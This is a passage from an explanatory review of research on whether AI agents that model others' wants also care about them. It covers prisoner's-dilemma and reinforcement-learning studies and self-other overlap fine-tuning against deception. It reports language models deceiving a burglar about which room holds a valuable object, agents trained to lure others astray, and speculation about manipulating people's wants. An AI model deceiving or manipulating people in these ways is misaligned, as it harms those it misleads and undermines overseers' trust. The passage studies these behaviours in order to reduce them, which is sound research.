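Reversing the sign of the reward would train the robot to frustrate shoppers, which would require the same concept of what they want. Knowing what someone wants is just as useful to a person who doesn't care about their welfare. If berries cost 3 coins and a trader learns that a shopper would pay 5, the trader can stock berries or raise the price to 5. Competition can reward harmful uses of this knowledge. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents optimised only for winning drifted towards deceptive strategies.

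Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated modelling from caring in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent predicts its partner's next move and scores its own options by

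U = (1 − λ)·E[own points] + λ·E[partner's points]

where the researchers set λ, the weight on the partner's points. Some agents also learned about their partner as they played, estimating traits such as how cooperative it was and how strongly it reciprocated. (They already knew the partner's payoffs, so they didn't have to infer what it wanted from each round.)

| Both agents | Rounds in which both cooperated |
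|---|---|
| λ = 0, no learning about the partner | 0% |
| λ = 0, learning about the partner | 0% |
| λ = 0.6, learning about the partner | 95% |

A little algebra explains the table. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability q, whatever it does itself, then cooperating has the higher score when

λ > (1 + q)/5

With λ at 0, this is never true. These agents looked only one round ahead, so no prediction could have made them cooperate, and the first two rows follow from the design. The experiment clearly demonstrates that modelling and caring are different, but that result was almost guaranteed.

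With λ at 0.6, the condition holds even if the partner is certain to defect, so the caring agents kept cooperating with selfish partners and earned about 5 points less per round than those partners. Learning about the partner had a small effect near the threshold. It raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% when an agent with λ at 0.4 was paired with a more caring partner.

Foresight can make a less caring agent behave well. With λ at 0.3 and a partner that copied the agent's last move, the agent cooperated 47% of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95% when it looked two rounds ahead. Much of this extra cooperation probably comes from expecting the partner to cooperate in return, so it might stop once the partner could no longer respond. An overseer who saw only the cooperation couldn't tell how much the agent cared.

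Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, found a similar split in agents that learned by reinforcement. One agent had food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had no other supply. Each agent's energy could drop from high to low at any step, and only food restored it. The agent with the food earned reward for reducing its own drive D, a measure of how far its energy was from the preferred level. Letting it observe the partner's energy didn't lead it to share. It did share when the researchers added the partner's drive to its own:

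D = D_self + 0.5·D_partner

This combined drive made an agent hand over food even when it couldn't observe the partner's energy, but it did so indiscriminately. An agent that could observe the partner's energy could model when the partner needed help, so it passed food more often when that energy was low.

They then hid the partner's energy from direct view. Each agent instead showed an "expression" of five numbers, which the same fixed network computed from each agent's energy. The agent with the food trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to its partner's expression. In a version where this agent also had to carry the food along a corridor, the pair survived an average of 2,812 steps when the agent had the combined drive and received the decoded energy as an input. With an untrained decoder, the average fell to 1,182. When the agent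 decoded its partner's energy but had only its own drive, the pair survived an average of 342 steps.

This is a small working example of using a readout in the reward. The decoder learned only from the agent's own body, so the reward couldn't distort it. But it recovered a need rather than a preference, and it worked because both agents showed their energy in the same way and neither could fake it. A machine couldn't learn to read our wants by studying itself if its own wants were unlike ours.

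### Training self and other to overlap

One attempt to change how models treat others acts directly on their representations. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took their inspiration from evidence that unusually altruistic people show more similar brain responses to their own distress and other people's. They wrote pairs of prompts about a planned theft. In one, the model is the thief and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, the thief is Bob, and the model has to suggest a room to him. They then fine-tuned the model to reduce

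L = MSE(A_self, A_other)

the mean squared difference between its activations on the two prompts, measured at one layer.

In the test, the model and a burglar both want to steal the same expensive object, and the burglar asks which room it is in. Naming the room with a cheap object counts as deception. The table shows how often three language models deceived him:

| Model | Before training | With a request to be honest | After overlap training |
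|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The two larger models lost a little general ability, and the smallest lost none. All three still identified where Bob mistakenly thought an object was with at least 95% accuracy. In a new story about a treasure hunt, the deception rate fell from about 100% to zero in the larger models but stayed at 99.7% in the smallest. In another about escaping a locked room, the smallest model's rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%, and the larger models' rates fell below 7%.

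These effects are large, but the model may simply have learned to name the valuable room whoever asks, without changing its attitude to Bob. A thief recommending a room to himself will name the valuable one. Training the model to process Bob's prompt in the same way pushes it towards the same answer, which happens to be honest. Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method only with a request for honesty. Training on honest answers for equally long would be a stronger comparison.

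The internal measurements are inconclusive. Deception almost disappeared in Gemma, and the difference between self and other shrank from 11 to 7.67 across the attention layers, but it stayed at 0.527 across another type of layer. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method as driven mainly by intuition, and notes that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent self and other. Carauleanu and colleagues say on their summary page that they don't claim the results extend to all forms of deception or to real-world use.

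The same team tried the method on a reinforcement learning agent. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal. A red agent didn't, and tended to follow the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark. They then added an overlap loss that compared the blue agent's activations when the red agent was in view with those when it was out of sight. A second term kept the blue agent's movements close to those of its original policy. Afterwards, the blue agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for deception was still in place.

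But an easy way to make those two sets of activations match is to ignore the red agent. The blue agent would then head straight for the goal and look honest. If that happened, the training reduced deception by weakening the agent's model of others, which would make it no better at helping anyone. Probing for the red agent's position before and after training could test this. The researchers also kept the overlap loss on throughout, so we don't know whether further training on the deceptive reward alone would have undone its effect.

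For future work, Carauleanu and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents its user's. This would bear directly on wants, but the loss falls equally whichever representation moves toward the other. The model might come to share the user's preferences or to assume that the user shares its own. A useful assistant also has to remember preferences it doesn't share, such as a user's liking for berries.

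### Pairing theory of mind with kindness

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes giving an agent the ability to model others and a motive to help them at the same time. The motive is to maximise the future rewards of everyone the agent knows about. In simplified notation, with Rⱼ for person j's reward function, the agent chooses actions to maximise

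Σⱼ E[ Σₖ γᵏ·Rⱼ(k) ]

Some parts of the proposed language model learn to behave from reward, and others learn to predict from errors. To take someone else's perspective in a conversation, the model swaps the names on the messages and predicts how that person would respond. It then trains on the reward it expects the person to receive.

This only partly resembles Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires, because Hewson's model also has shared components that learn from both signals. Reward could therefore still distort what the predictive parts rely on.

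Hewson reports no experiments on the proposal and leaves open how the model would infer other people's reward functions, which is the step that requires a concept of what they want. The starting assumption is that other people's reward functions resemble the model's own, which would be risky for a machine that has never been hungry or tired.

Even if the agent knew exactly what everyone wanted, the objective would still need to specify how to compare one person's reward with another's when they conflict. And if the agent can influence what people want, it can raise the total reward by persuading them to want whatever is easiest to supply. A robot with too many apples might do better by persuading someone who loves berries to want apples than by finding her berries. Hewson acknowledges that the ability to simulate people's thoughts could be used to manipulate them, but considers it essential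 for empathy.
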